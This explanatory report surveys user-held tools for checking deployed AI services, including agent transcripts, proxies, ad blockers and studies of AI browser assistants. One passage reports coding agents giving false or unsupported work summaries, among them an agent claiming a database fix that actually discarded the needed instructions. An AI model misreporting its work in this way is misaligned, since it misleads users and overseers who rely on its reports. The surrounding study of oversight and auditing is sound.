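# User-held tools for independently checking what deployed AI systems are doing

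## What a user can see of an AI service and what a check has to show

User-held checking tools are programs and methods that let users of an AI service examine what it does without the permission or help of the company that runs it. That company, the operator, controls the servers, so users mostly have to rely on its account of what happens there. Some tools already address a similar problem on the web. Ad blockers stop a page's requests to advertising and tracking companies, and certificate transparency provides public logs of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. An AI service is harder to check because most of what matters happens on the operator's servers. How much a user can learn depends first on which parts of the service run on those servers and which run on the user's own device.

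### One request, there and back

When a user types a question into a chatbot's web page, the browser encrypts it and sends it to the operator's server. The operator's software puts the system prompt, a set of instructions for the model, ahead of the message. It adds the earlier conversation and anything it has looked up or stored about the user, then picks a model and runs it. The server sends the answer back to the page. The user can see the page, the question, the answer and, through the developer tools in most browsers, a list of the network requests that the page made. The system prompt, the choice of model, the storage of the conversation and any later use of it for training stay on the server, where the user does not normally see them.

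The model that answers a user can change from one message to the next. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 with a router, software that picks one of several models for each request (Fortune, 2025). The next month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, announced tests of another router that could send a sensitive or emotional message to a different model mid-conversation. The Decoder reported that users got no notice of the switch unless they asked. Turley said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2025), that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but users had only the operator's word that the answer was correct.

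An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by taking actions, can do part of this work on the user's machine. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) describes a loop in which the model requests a tool, a local program that might read a file or run a command. The agent runs the tool on the user's machine and returns the output to the model, and the loop repeats until the model gives a final answer. *Building an Internal Coding Agent at Zup* (2026) describes an agent that the company Zup built for its own developers. A server sends the model the system prompt, the history and a list of tools. When the model requests a tool, the server relays the request to a client program on the developer's computer and collects the result. Every command that runs on the user's machine therefore has to arrive there in a form the machine can execute, so the user can record it.

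Agents differ in which parts run on the user's device and which run on a server. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs locally and sends prompts and model outputs over an encrypted connection, according to Anthropic's *Data usage*. By default, it also keeps plain-text transcripts on the user's disk for 30 days. These contain whatever passes through a tool, such as file contents and command output. Anthropic notes that they can also include the system prompt, which the server supplies in Zup's design. Anthropic also offers a web version, which copies the user's code to a virtual machine that Anthropic manages and routes all outgoing traffic through a proxy. The user's device then has no direct record of the agent's work, even if the work is the same as it would be locally.

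An AI agent running on a user's computer leaves signs there, even if the user has no transcript of what it did. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) presents a Windows tool that looks for these signs in the list of running programs, open network connections, recent domain-name lookups, the registry and files on disk. The tool sends nothing over the network.

### Four questions

A user who wants to check a service has to find out what the agent did, where the data went, which model and settings produced the answer, and whether someone steered the answer for their own benefit.

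An agent's closing summary is weak evidence of what it did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 such reports with the session records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. In one session, the agent reported a fix to ensure that the right database tables existed. The code for the fix had discarded every instruction for creating them, and the user found out by restarting the server and seeing the same errors.

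Summaries also leave out a great deal. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) found that, across 5,851 sessions, reports referred to about one action in eleven. Much of this omission is reasonable, since nobody wants a line for every file opened, but it doesn't help a user who needs to know whether the agent deleted a folder or contacted an outside address. Both studies draw on SWE-chat, a public collection of developers' sessions, so they are not independent, and neither covers agents that shop or answer mail. Both also rely on a better source than the summaries, the log of tool calls, which the surrounding software, not the agent, writes as the calls run.

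A user's device can show that a file left it and which address it went to, but not what the operator did with it afterward. In May 2025, in *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litig*, US magistrate judge Ona T. Wang (2025) ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI began keeping deleted and temporary chats in mid-May and did not tell users until June 5. The obligation ended on September 26, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). This kind of retention leaves no trace on the page or in the traffic, and neither does retention allowed by exceptions in an operator's own terms. For example, under the "zero data retention" arrangement that it offers some business customers, Anthropic may still keep a session for up to two years if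 it flags a policy violation.

A response may carry a precise, dated model name, but the provider fills in that name, and the user can't confirm it from the label alone. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models through an API, the interface by which other software sends requests. None published anything that would let an outsider confirm that the system behind a response is the one its safety documents describe. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat for nineteen months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases. The name also covers only the model, so a new system prompt or content filter can change the answers without changing the name.

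Steering is the hardest of the four to see. A hotel recommendation reads the same whether the model picked the hotel on its merits or because the system prompt contained an instruction to favour it. A user cannot tell which from a single answer, because they would need to compare it with the answer they would have received without any such instruction.

| Question | Open to the user | Out of the user's sight |
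|---|---|---|
| What the agent did | Commands, changed files and connections, if the agent runs on the user's device | Actions on the operator's machines |
| Where the data went | What left the device, and the first address it went to | Storage, onward sharing, training |
| Which model and settings answered | The outputs, and the model name that the operator supplies | The model itself, routing, usually the system prompt |
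| Whether someone steered the answer | The answer, and answers to other people or to altered questions | Hidden instructions, payments, ranking rules |

### Three kinds of operator

How much the evidence visible to a user is worth depends on the operator. Some operators make mistakes, such as leaving a logging option on after a test or sending a request to the wrong model. They hide nothing, so almost any competent observation can expose the fault, and their own records help. Other operators cut corners when they expect nobody to look, perhaps by serving a cheaper model at busy hours. Others study the checks and build the service to defeat them.

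Cryptographers have a similar scale. Aumann and Lindell, in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, set out in 2007 from two standard types: the semi-honest party, who follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, and the malicious party, who may do anything at all. Between them they placed the covert party, who is willing to cheat but does not want to be caught. They thought this the realistic model for much of business and politics, where exposure costs reputation. (The operator who merely blunders has no exact counterpart in their scheme, since a semi-honest party follows the protocol correctly.)

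A check can deter a covert party without making cheating impossible, if its deterrence factor is high enough. Aumann and Lindell use this term, written ε, for the minimum probability that an attempt to cheat is caught. If cheating brings a gain G and exposure brings a loss L, a party that weighs the two has reason to stay honest once ε × L exceeds G. When the loss is twenty times the gain, any chance of exposure above 5% is enough. In Aumann and Lindell's basic protocol, one side prepares two copies of a scrambled computation and the other picks one at random to open and inspect, which gives an ε of one half. Ten copies raise it to nine tenths. The protocol works because the cheat cannot know in advance which copy will stay closed. Similarly, the operator of an AI service must not be able to tell a user's check from ordinary use. If it can, it can behave well only during the check, and ε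 falls towards zero.

A tool that reads the transcript an agent's client program writes to disk works well when the operator makes mistakes, because a command that went wrong appears in the file. If the operator cuts corners on the server, the transcript may be accurate but not show the misconduct, which happens elsewhere. An operator set on defeating the tool also writes the client program, and can ship an update that omits certain entries. The user then needs a record from the operating system or the network, which the operator's software does not produce. Even that record does not show what happens on the operator's servers. Data can leave the user's machine inside the ordinary encrypted connection, and the server can pass it on to anyone.

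### Kinds of evidence

Observation on one device gives the most direct evidence, and that evidence is strong for whatever passes through that device. It cannot show whether other people get the same treatment, so users have to pool their observations to find out. Pooling also reveals events too rare for one person to notice, though volunteers are seldom a representative sample of all users.

Neither method does much to establish a cause. A controlled comparison helps establish one by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. For example, a user can send the same question from two test accounts that differ only in apparent income. Since a model can answer the same question differently each time, one pair of answers is weak evidence, and the comparison needs many repetitions. Statistical tests can then calculate the probability of getting such results under a given assumption, such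 as that the advertised model produced them.

Comparisons and tests of this sort are usually black-box checks, in which the checker sends inputs and judges the system only by its outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) lists their weaknesses: the possible inputs are far too many to cover, the checker cannot examine a filter separately from the model behind it, and a developer who knows the test can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the least an audit should have, and that it yields concrete evidence about the actual system, guaranteed to match its behaviour in practice. That guarantee seems too strong for a hosted service, because it depends on the operator serving the checker what it serves everyone else,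 which the third kind of operator will avoid doing. Contracts can also be an obstacle. Abraham and Bucknall found that the terms of six of their nine providers either restrict benchmarking outright or contain clauses on competing products that could cover it.

Cryptographic proof rests on mathematics and leaves much less to judgement. Its simplest part is the hash, a short fingerprint of fixed length that a program computes from a file of any size. NIST, the US standards institute, notes that changing a single bit of the input gives a completely different result. Under NIST's definition, an approved hash function also makes it computationally infeasible to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. Someone who kept yesterday's hash of a log can therefore detect an alteration today by computing the hash again, but they need the log to do so. The hosting company Replicate labels each model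 version with a hash, which Abraham and Bucknall regard as the strongest such link in their sample. A customer who never holds the model file cannot recompute that hash and still relies on the host to run the file that matches.

A digital signature uses two matching keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed this exact text and that nobody has changed it since. According to NIST's *digital signature* entry, a signature does not hide the text. It also does not show that the text is true, so an operator can put a valid signature on a false log.

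*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) ranks evidence by the strongest opponent whose tampering it would reveal. An agent's own account ranks lowest because it reveals no tampering. Logs that the provider controls reveal changes by the agent, but not by the provider. When an outside witness holds the fingerprints of signed records, those records also reveal later rewriting by the provider. Records made under remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware signs a statement of what software it is running, rank highest. They can also reveal fabrication at the source, provided the hardware is sound.

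An accurate record can still be incomplete. A company that takes fingerprints of public web addresses found 74 readings that ended at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the limit of its instrument. A hash of such a reading can be correct, signed and witnessed, yet cover only the first part of a page. Similarly, a user can have a flawless log of an agent's file edits but no record of its network connections.

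The remaining kind of evidence is theory, which works out what a check could achieve under stated assumptions. Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate, for example, that an internal audit team using a second agent from the same model family, and working from the provider's logs, would report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle see. This figure is not a measurement but follows from two assumptions: 90% of the misses come from causes that the two agents share, and the team reports 60% of what it finds. Other assumptions would change the number, but shared causes can also lead to misses when a user asks one chatbot to check a closely related one.

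### What an alarm is worth

Most of these methods make errors, and the damage that errors do depends on how common misconduct is. Suppose that 1% of sessions involve misconduct, and that a tool catches 90% of those but also raises an alarm in 5% of the sessions where nothing is wrong, its false positive rate. Out of 10,000 sessions, 100 involve misconduct and the tool flags 90 of them. Of the 9,900 clean sessions it flags 495. That makes 585 alarms, of which 90 are right:

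0.01 × 0.90 / (0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.05) ≈ 0.154

Only about 15% of the alarms point to real misconduct. A flagged session is still about fifteen times more likely to involve misconduct than one picked at random, but an accusation based on a single alarm would usually be wrong. Detecting every case would raise the share of correct alarms to only 17%, whereas cutting the false positive rate to 0.5% would raise it to about 65%.

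In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson did this arithmetic for software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The example was a small site with a million log entries a day, including ten from each of two intrusions. Even a detector that missed nothing would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, more than missed attacks, limit what such systems can do. Studies of plant operators suggested that most people lose faith in an alarm well before half of its warnings are false.

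Pooling alarms from many sessions can give stronger evidence than a single alarm. With an honest operator, the tool above would raise about 500 alarms in 10,000 sessions, and that total would typically vary by about 22 by chance. A total of 585 is therefore good evidence that something is wrong, though it doesn't show which sessions are affected. This inference depends on the 5% false positive rate being accurate. If the true rate were 5.9%, an honest operator would produce about the same count.

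False alarms also weaken deterrence. Aumann and Lindell require that their protocol announce cheating only when it has happened. A tool that catches 90% of misconduct appears to have a deterrence factor of 0.9, but on these numbers 85% of its alarms are false, so an operator facing one can reply that it is probably false.

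## Ad blockers and tracker detectors

An ad blocker can tolerate more false alarms than a tool that accuses an operator of misconduct. If it blocks the wrong thing, a picture goes missing or a button stops working, and the user can turn the blocker off for that page. Ad blockers are also common, and *Privacy vs. Profit* (2025) cites an estimate that 31.5% of internet users have one. Websites and advertising companies have spent well over a decade trying to get past ad blockers, so the history of these tools is a good test of how long a user-held tool can keep working against opponents who lose money because of it.

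### How a blocker decides

The first file that a browser receives from a news site consists largely of instructions to fetch other things, such as pictures, fonts and scripts. Each needs its own request, and many requests go to outside companies, known as third parties. An ad blocker is a browser extension, a small program that the user adds to the browser. In the classic design, the browser shows the extension every request before sending it, along with the type of item and the page that requested it. The extension compares these details with a filter list, a shared list of rules naming the addresses and page elements to block. If a rule matches, the browser cancels the request before it reaches the outside company; otherwise, it sends the request as usual. Other rules then hide the empty boxes where ads would have been. A tracker detector makes the same comparison but logs the match instead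 of cancelling the request.

One line is enough to stop requests to Google Analytics, a service that measures website visits:

`||google-analytics.com^`

In the rule `||google-analytics.com^`, the two bars match the domain and all its subdomains, and the caret marks the end of the domain name. The rule works on every site that uses Google Analytics in the ordinary way. A match is strong evidence that the page tried to contact Google Analytics, because the browser itself reports the request.

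Volunteers write most of these rules. *Agentic AI* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2026) reports that a small group maintains EasyList, the standard list for blocking ads, with contributions from the public. Anyone can read the list, dispute a rule, or copy the list and run a different version. The drawbacks of this openness are that old rules pile up and corrections depend on a few people. Research cited in the paper found that about 90% of EasyList's rules for blocking requests went unused in typical browsing, and that mistaken rules could survive for weeks or months. Maintainers also cannot list a tracker until somebody has noticed it.

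Privacy Badger, a browser extension that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, released in 2014, originally detected trackers by their behaviour rather than from a list compiled by volunteers. It blocked a third-party domain after seeing it apparently track the user on three different sites, for example with an identifying cookie. This method can catch trackers that no volunteer has found, but it also made each copy of the extension different, because each learned from one person's browsing. In 2020, after a warning from Google's security researchers, the EFF acknowledged that a website could exploit these differences to recognise a user or learn something about their browsing history. It turned local learning off by default, so most users now rely on a list that the EFF's own crawler builds from automated visits to websites.

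### What large crawls found

In January 2016, Princeton researchers Englehardt and Narayanan sent automated browsers to the home pages of the million most popular websites (*Online Tracking*, 2016). Their program, OpenWPM, runs a full copy of Firefox and records its traffic, its cookies and the calls that scripts make to the browser. The main crawl took 14 days, reached 917,261 sites and recorded more than 90 million requests. More than 81,000 third parties appeared on at least two sites, but only 123 appeared on more than 1% of sites.

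A simple count of sites gives too much weight to pages that hardly anyone visits. Englehardt and Narayanan therefore proposed a measure called prominence, which adds up the inverse popularity rank of every site s on which a third party t appears:

Prominence(t) = Σ 1 / rank(s)

A tracker on the sites ranked 1, 10 and 100 scores 1.11, while one on all 1,000 sites ranked from 100,001 to 101,000 scores about 0.01, because an average user would rarely encounter it.

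Englehardt and Narayanan also tested Ghostery, a blocking extension with its own list, on a crawl of 55,000 sites. Ghostery cut the average number of third parties per site from 17.7 to 3.3. Almost all the prominent third parties that remained were content-delivery networks or widgets such as maps, which Ghostery does not try to block. It was less effective against trackers with a prominence below 0.1, presumably because the people who compile its list by hand are less likely to have come across them.

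The crawl also gives some evidence that exposure changes behaviour. In canvas fingerprinting, a script makes the browser draw text and shapes, usually out of sight, then uses tiny differences in the result to recognise the device without a cookie. Researchers drew attention to the practice in 2014. By 2016 the most prominent trackers had largely dropped it, which Englehardt and Narayanan took as a sign that the public backlash had worked, but the number of domains using it had risen considerably. This pattern fits Aumann and Lindell's covert party, since a well-known company has much more reputation to lose than an obscure one.

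Automated visits also have weaknesses. Englehardt and Narayanan's main crawl looked only at home pages. When they added four inner pages for each of the top 10,000 sites, the average number of third parties rose from 22 to 34. Websites can also treat a robot differently from a person. On the top 100 sites, a stripped-down browser that researchers often used at the time loaded about 30% fewer HTML files than OpenWPM, partly because many sites did not serve it ads. When Englehardt and Narayanan disguised it as Firefox, the gap shrank to 10%.

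Blacklight made this kind of measurement available to people who would never run a crawler. The Markup's *How We Built a Real-time Privacy Inspector* (2020) explains how it works. The user enters a web address, and a fresh browser on a rented server visits the site and runs seven tests. To check for key logging, Blacklight types invented details, including a name and a card number, into every field without pressing the submit button. It then searches the outgoing traffic for those details, including encoded and hashed versions, to see whether the site sends what visitors type before they submit it.

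The Markup ran Blacklight on the 100,000 most popular sites in 2020 and got results for 81,617. Of these, 4% logged keystrokes, 15% loaded scripts from companies known to record whole visits, and 74% loaded some Google tracking technology. Only 13% loaded no third-party cookies or tracking requests. When The Markup repeated the tests on 1,000 sites from a home connection in New York, the results differed slightly, with 4% of the sites logging keystrokes, compared with 6% from the rented server. The tool's results also don't show why a site logs keystrokes, which might be to complete an address automatically. The Markup therefore advises users to treat a result as a reason to investigate further.

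CalMatters, the newsroom that now includes The Markup, says Blacklight has run more than 18 million scans. It also says the tool contributed to investigations that found government websites sharing sensitive personal information with Meta and Google, and that led to lawsuits and the removal of tracking code. Those cases depended on visible requests to an outside company. Blacklight's test for ad trackers ignores requests to the site's own domain, where more of the tracking has moved since 2020.

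### How websites and trackers responded

Some publishers try to detect ad blockers. A script places bait on the page, such as an empty box with a name typical of ads, and checks whether it has disappeared. If it has, the page displays a request to turn off the blocker or withholds the article. Gamba and colleagues report that publishers used such scripts on roughly 6–7% of high-traffic sites, and that list maintainers responded with rules targeting the scripts. In field experiments at Forbes, denying access to readers who used ad blockers reduced their engagement, especially among less loyal readers.

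Other companies made deals with the toolmaker. In 2011 Eyeo, the company behind Adblock Plus, began letting through ads that met its standards for unobtrusiveness, and it charged larger advertisers for this. German courts upheld the arrangement. uBlock Origin, a blocker by the independent developer Raymond Hill, never adopted it. An operator can also use its terms of service against the people who make a tool, as Facebook did with research extensions.

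Disguising a tracker costs the publisher less than either approach. A site can create an address such as metrics.example.com and make it an alias for a tracking company's server, a technique called CNAME cloaking. The browser then appears to be contacting the site itself. *SST-Guard* (Jazlan, Gamero-Garrido and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study that found this on 9.98% of the top 10,000 sites. A blocker can still look up where the alias leads if the browser allows it.

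Server-side tracking removes that clue as well. The browser sends the data to a server that the site controls or rents, and that server forwards it to the tracking company. In August 2020, Google introduced a version of Google Analytics that works this way. Meta, TikTok and other advertising companies offer their own server connections, and some promote them as less vulnerable to ad blockers. Jazlan and colleagues list OpenAI among the recent additions.

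Jazlan and colleagues built SST-Guard, a browser extension that detects Google's version of server-side tracking. It relies on the fact that a site can rename the data it sends but usually cannot change its form. For example, Google Analytics gives each browser an identifier made of two long numbers separated by a dot, whatever the site calls the field that holds it. SST-Guard looks for 38 such patterns in the page's requests, cookies and script variables, and a classifier trained on ordinary Google Analytics traffic then weighs the matches. SST-Guard detected server-side tracking on 401 of the 403 sites where Google's own debugging tool had confirmed it.

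In the same test, a classifier that used cookies alone missed no site with server-side tracking, but only 44% of its alarms were right, because Google Analytics cookies also appear on pages that send no data to Google Analytics. A classifier that examined individual requests was right in 98% of its alarms and missed about 2% of the relevant requests. Jazlan and colleagues therefore used it in their crawl of the 150,000 most popular sites, and found server-side Google Analytics on 6,314 of them.

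EasyPrivacy, the sister list of EasyList for trackers, turned out to block 93.5% of the 40,199 requests they had found. This is a better result for the volunteers than the talk of "server-side" tracking might suggest, but it depends heavily on website owners leaving the default settings alone. One of the rules that did much of the work is:

`?v=2&tid=G-$~third-party`

The rule matches requests containing the version number and account code that Google Analytics normally includes, and its last part limits it to requests that stay on the site's own domain. A publisher can defeat the rule by encoding the request, as 223 sites did. On 166 sites, EasyPrivacy blocked none of the requests. SST-Guard still detected 216 of the 223 sites that encoded requests, using their cookies and script variables. After Jazlan and colleagues reported their findings, EasyPrivacy's maintainers added 26 rules.

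| Route of the tracking data | What the browser can see | What can still detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to the tracking company | A request to a known outside address | One list rule for all sites |
| Through an alias of the site's own address | A request to the site | Looking up where the alias leads |
| Through the site's server, which forwards it | A request to the site, perhaps encoded | Rules for typical request formats, or SST-Guard's patterns |
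| From the site's server, using data it already holds | Nothing | No browser tool |

SST-Guard works only if Google's identifiers reach the browser. If the site's server reports a purchase from its own records, there is nothing in the browser to inspect. Chatbots pose a similar problem. Users have to send their questions to the operator's own address to use the service, so no filter rule can separate a request for an answer from the collection of data for advertising. Traffic studies of AI assistants have the same limit.

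### Two forecasts of the contest

In 2017 Storey, Reisman, Mayer and Narayanan argued in *The Future of Ad Blocking* that the ad-blocking arms race need not continue indefinitely, and that users had important advantages in it. A browser extension has more power than the scripts on a page, so it can hide from them, much as some malicious software hides from an operating system. The law also requires advertisers to make ads recognisable to people. A blocker could therefore look for the same cues that people use, such as the word "Sponsored", which advertisers could not remove without breaking the rules. Storey and colleagues called this approach perceptual ad blocking and built working prototypes.

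Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues argued against that idea in *AdVersarial* (2019). If a blocker looks for the label in the page's code, the publisher can scramble the code without changing how the page looks. The blocker then has to use an image classifier to judge what appears on the screen, and changes that a person hardly notices can fool such classifiers. Tramèr and colleagues tested seven ad detectors and misled each of them with altered ads, ad labels or ordinary content. In one demonstration, a user posted an altered image on Facebook that made the blocker remove someone else's post. The publisher also has more time, because it can test changes against a copy of the blocker until one works, while the blocker has to decide as the page loads.

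Tramèr and colleagues showed that publishers could defeat an ad blocker that recognizes ads visually. Popular blockers still succeed mainly by using lists, so publishers have little reason to try, and the contest over visual detection has barely begun. Tramèr and colleagues' result matters more for a tool that would read a chatbot's answers and flag disguised advertising, because an operator with a copy of the detector could reword the advertising until the detector passed it.

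Storey and colleagues have been partly right about visible ads, which blockers still remove from most pages. The law gives users no comparable help against tracking, since a tracking request carries no label and can move to a server. Storey and colleagues' technical argument also assumed that browsers would keep giving extensions more power than they give web pages. Google, which makes the most popular browser and earns much of its income from advertising, has since reduced extensions' power.

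### Chrome's move to Manifest V3

Every extension has a manifest, a file that specifies what the extension may do. Under version 2 of Chrome's manifest format, a blocker's own code could examine each request and decide whether to block it before the browser sent it. Version 3 instead requires the blocker to give Chrome a set of rules in advance, and Chrome does the matching itself. *Privacy vs. Profit* gives a maximum of 330,000 predefined rules across all the extensions in a browser. A blocker can also add some rules while it runs.

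Google gave security, privacy and speed as its reasons. The old format gave extensions a great deal of power, and some abused it. Version 3 also forbids extensions from fetching new code from a server after installation. *Malicious GenAI Chrome Extensions* (2025) notes that this lets Chrome Web Store reviewers inspect all of an extension's code. These are real benefits, but Google could have chosen a different balance. Firefox kept the older interface for blocking requests, and uBlock Origin still works fully there. Brave, a browser built on the same base as Chrome, applies the volunteers' lists itself.

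According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, Chrome had disabled version 2 extensions for everyone by July 24, 2025, and users could no longer turn them back on. Some users still did, through a setting left over in Chrome's code. Tech Times announced in the headline of *Google Kills uBlock Origin in Chrome June 30* (2026) that no workaround would remain after Chrome 150 removed the setting. Android Authority confirmed afterwards that Google removed it in June. Google's timeline has no entry for that month, and its next entry is August 31, 2026, when the last version 2 extensions left the Chrome Web Store.

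The headline was slightly early. Tech Times' article mentions another workaround that would last until Chrome 151, about four weeks later. PiunikaWeb (2026) explains that Chrome 150 users could unfreeze the disabled switch by editing the extensions page with the browser's developer tools. According to Google's timeline, people who stay on Chrome 138 or earlier instead of upgrading keep the old extensions they have installed, but those extensions get no updates.

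*Privacy vs. Profit* tested whether the new versions of four ad blockers worked worse than the old ones. In November 2024 its researchers ran ten copies of Chrome on 114 websites with ads. One copy had no blocker, eight each had the old or new version of Adblock Plus, AdGuard, Stands or uBlock, and one had all four new versions. The old and new versions blocked almost the same number of ads, with a difference of 0.04 per site. The new versions blocked 1.62 more trackers per site on average, but a gap of that size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.54). Two further samples, of 191 and 185 sites, gave similar results. The most visible loss was cosmetic. In 14 of 100 comparisons only the new version left empty boxes on the page, and in two only the old version did.

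These results make a large loss on ordinary sites unlikely, but the p-value implies a margin of error of about five trackers either way, so the data would also fit a loss of three or four per site. The researchers treated the old and new groups as independent samples, although every blocker visited the same sites. A site-by-site comparison would probably have been more precise. More important, they removed sites that try to prevent ad blocking and did not study video ads. Blockers would be most likely to need live filtering in those cases, so the study leaves open how well the new versions work against publishers who try to defeat them.

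The version 3 rules restricted tools that check pages less than tools that block content. SST-Guard is a version 3 extension, and it can still read a page's requests, cookies and script variables. Under the current rules, an extension could read the same data on a chatbot's web page. But its access would depend on the browser's maker, and when that maker also runs the chatbot, as Google does with Gemini, the tool is not fully independent of the operator.

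### When the tool spies on its user

A program that can check what a website does with a user's data can usually copy that data too. The Decoder's *Security researchers catch "privacy" browser extensions siphoning AI chats* reports that researchers at the security company Koi found eight extensions secretly collecting conversations with ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and other chatbots. The eight were the Chrome and Edge versions of four products and had a little over eight million users in total. Urban VPN Proxy, which promises a private internet connection, had about 7.3 million of those users, while Urban Ad Blocker had only about 16,500.

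An automatic update in July 2025 added the collection, which continued even when the user switched the VPN off. Only removing the extension stopped it. According to The Decoder, the provider's privacy policy allowed sharing browsing data with an affiliated company, BiScience, and using AI prompts for marketing analysis. The provider claimed in the Chrome Web Store that it did not sell data to third parties. Seven of the eight extensions carried a "Featured" badge from Google or Microsoft.

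SC Media's *Expert flags misuse of AI chatbot messages* describes how free add-ons can copy data this way. They replace the functions that a web page uses to send and receive data with their own versions, which pass everything along and keep a copy. Lee Dryburgh, an AI expert, ran 205 searches on a commercial database of copied chatbot conversations and retrieved about 490 prompts from at least 435 people. Some prompts included medical details and immigration status. The database gave each person a pseudonym but kept the full text, including any names in it.

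Manifest V3 did not prevent this. Google's timeline shows that extensions still using version 2 began losing their Featured badges in June 2024, so the ones with badges in Chrome must already have moved to version 3. Version 3 removed extensions' ability to block or change requests with live code, but an extension with permission to read a page can still read what the user types there. Tech Times therefore goes too far when it suggests that, under the new rules, a compromised extension cannot silently intercept passwords or inject code into pages.

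The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had already announced a settlement in a similar case in February 2024. Avast, which sold antivirus software and browser extensions, had promised to protect users from tracking. According to the FTC, it had collected its customers' browsing records since at least 2014 and sold them, through its subsidiary Jumpshot, to more than 100 other companies. Avast agreed to pay $16.5 million and to stop selling browsing data for advertising. It had closed Jumpshot in 2020, after journalists exposed the sales, so the penalty came four years after the practice ended. Enforcement of this kind may deter companies that care about their reputation, but it did not protect the people whose records Avast had already sold.

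Users can reduce the risk by choosing tools with open code, which outsiders can check for hidden copying. This helps only if the published code matches the version the store delivers, and the July 2025 update shows how quickly a trusted extension can change. Narrow permissions also limit the damage. A simple version 3 blocker can let Chrome do the matching and never see the user's requests, but a tool that checks a chatbot has to read the conversation. Restricting that tool to the chatbot's site protects the user's email and bank account but not the chat.

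Processing the data on the user's device helps most with the chat itself, and the user can check that this is happening by watching whether the extension contacts anyone. *Toward Transparent Web Browsing*, by Rauti, Salmi and colleagues, proposes an extension that would use a language model to warn people when a website leaks sensitive information, such as a search for "anxiety" on a mental health site. They have not yet built it. The model could run on the user's device or in the cloud, but the cloud version would have to send that same search to another company for analysis.

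## Traffic and activity records of AI assistants and agents on the user's device

The browser encrypts what an extension sends, so a list of the addresses the extension contacts does not show the contents. To read them, a user can run a proxy, a program that passes messages between the browser and the internet. An AI agent works with local files and commands that never cross the network, so checking one also requires a log of its actions.

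### Reading an assistant's traffic

Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a connection, but users can read their own traffic by routing it through a proxy such as mitmproxy, which is free and open source. Normally a website proves its identity with a certificate signed by an organisation that the browser trusts. Mitmproxy instead presents the browser with a certificate it made itself for each site. The browser would usually reject this certificate, so the user first adds mitmproxy's root certificate to the browser's list of trusted signers. The browser then makes an encrypted connection to the proxy, and the proxy makes another to the real server. The proxy can read every message that passes through it and save it to a file.

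This works only with programs that accept the added certificate. Some apps accept only a certificate that their maker has built in, a practice called pinning, and refuse to connect through a proxy. An operator can also encrypt the contents a second time before sending them. The saved file also puts the user at risk because it contains passwords and private messages in readable form.

*Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025) used mitmproxy to study nine AI assistants that run as Chrome extensions. They were Monica, Sider, ChatGPT for Google, Merlin, MaxAI, Perplexity, HARPA AI, TinaMind and Copilot, according to UC Davis, where several of the researchers work. All nine answer questions alongside search results, chat about the page on screen and summarise it.

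The researchers tested each assistant on 20 websites. Ten were public, and the other ten contained private information behind a login, which the researchers accessed with their own accounts. On each site, they asked the assistant to summarize the page and then asked a question about something on it. Chrome labels an extension's background requests with the extension's identity, so the researchers could separate them from the page's own traffic. They identified trackers among the recipients of the extension's requests using public lists from Disconnect and DuckDuckGo.

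Most of the assistants sent the user's question to their maker's server, which could pass it to a model from a company such as OpenAI. ChatGPT for Google instead sent it straight to the user's ChatGPT account. Some assistants sent part of the page's text with the question, and others sent the page's full HTML. Merlin also sent what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on a US tax website, and it collected medical records from a university health portal.

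Some data went to other companies. Sider and Merlin sent chat identifiers to Google Analytics, as did TinaMind through a different Google address. Merlin also sent Google Analytics the text of the user's questions. MaxAI and HARPA AI sent data to the analytics company Mixpanel. Vekaria and colleagues found no sign that the assistants monitored clicks, scrolling or navigation when nobody was using them. However, Sider and Copilot responded automatically to Google searches, so a user could activate them without meaning to.

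If an assistant's model runs on a server, the assistant has to send a page there to summarise it, so sending the page is not by itself evidence of misconduct. Sending the social security number is harder to excuse, because it was not needed for a summary. The messages to Google Analytics and Mixpanel are the clearest finding, since neither analytics service helps produce an answer. The list of assistants that share data with trackers may be incomplete, because a maker could forward the same data from its own server, as websites do with server-side tracking, and the proxy would not show it.

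The study also gives a way to compare traffic with what a maker has declared. In the disclosures the researchers recorded, Merlin listed personal details and location but not the website content it was collecting. A user with a proxy could find such a discrepancy without the company's help. The researchers' instructions allow 45 minutes per extension. A journalist or consumer group can spend that long, but few people would repeat the work after every update.

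### Testing for a profile

Traffic does not show whether an operator builds a profile from the data it receives, so Vekaria and colleagues used the assistants' answers to test for one. They invented a persona, a rich millennial man from southern California who was interested in horses. In one scenario they revealed his location, age, gender, wealth and interest through search queries. In another they only browsed ten web pages, two for each attribute, and in a third they also had the assistant summarise those pages. They also did a control run without any of the revealing material.

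The researchers then asked the assistant a yes-or-no question about each attribute and asked it to suggest three holiday activities. They counted the suggestions as personalised if at least one involved horses, an interest unusual enough that a model would seldom suggest it by chance. Finally, they opened a new tab and repeated the questions to see whether the profile had persisted.

Monica and Sider used all five attributes in both the original tab and the new one. HARPA AI personalised its answers only in the original tab, and Perplexity and TinaMind showed no strong evidence of profiling.

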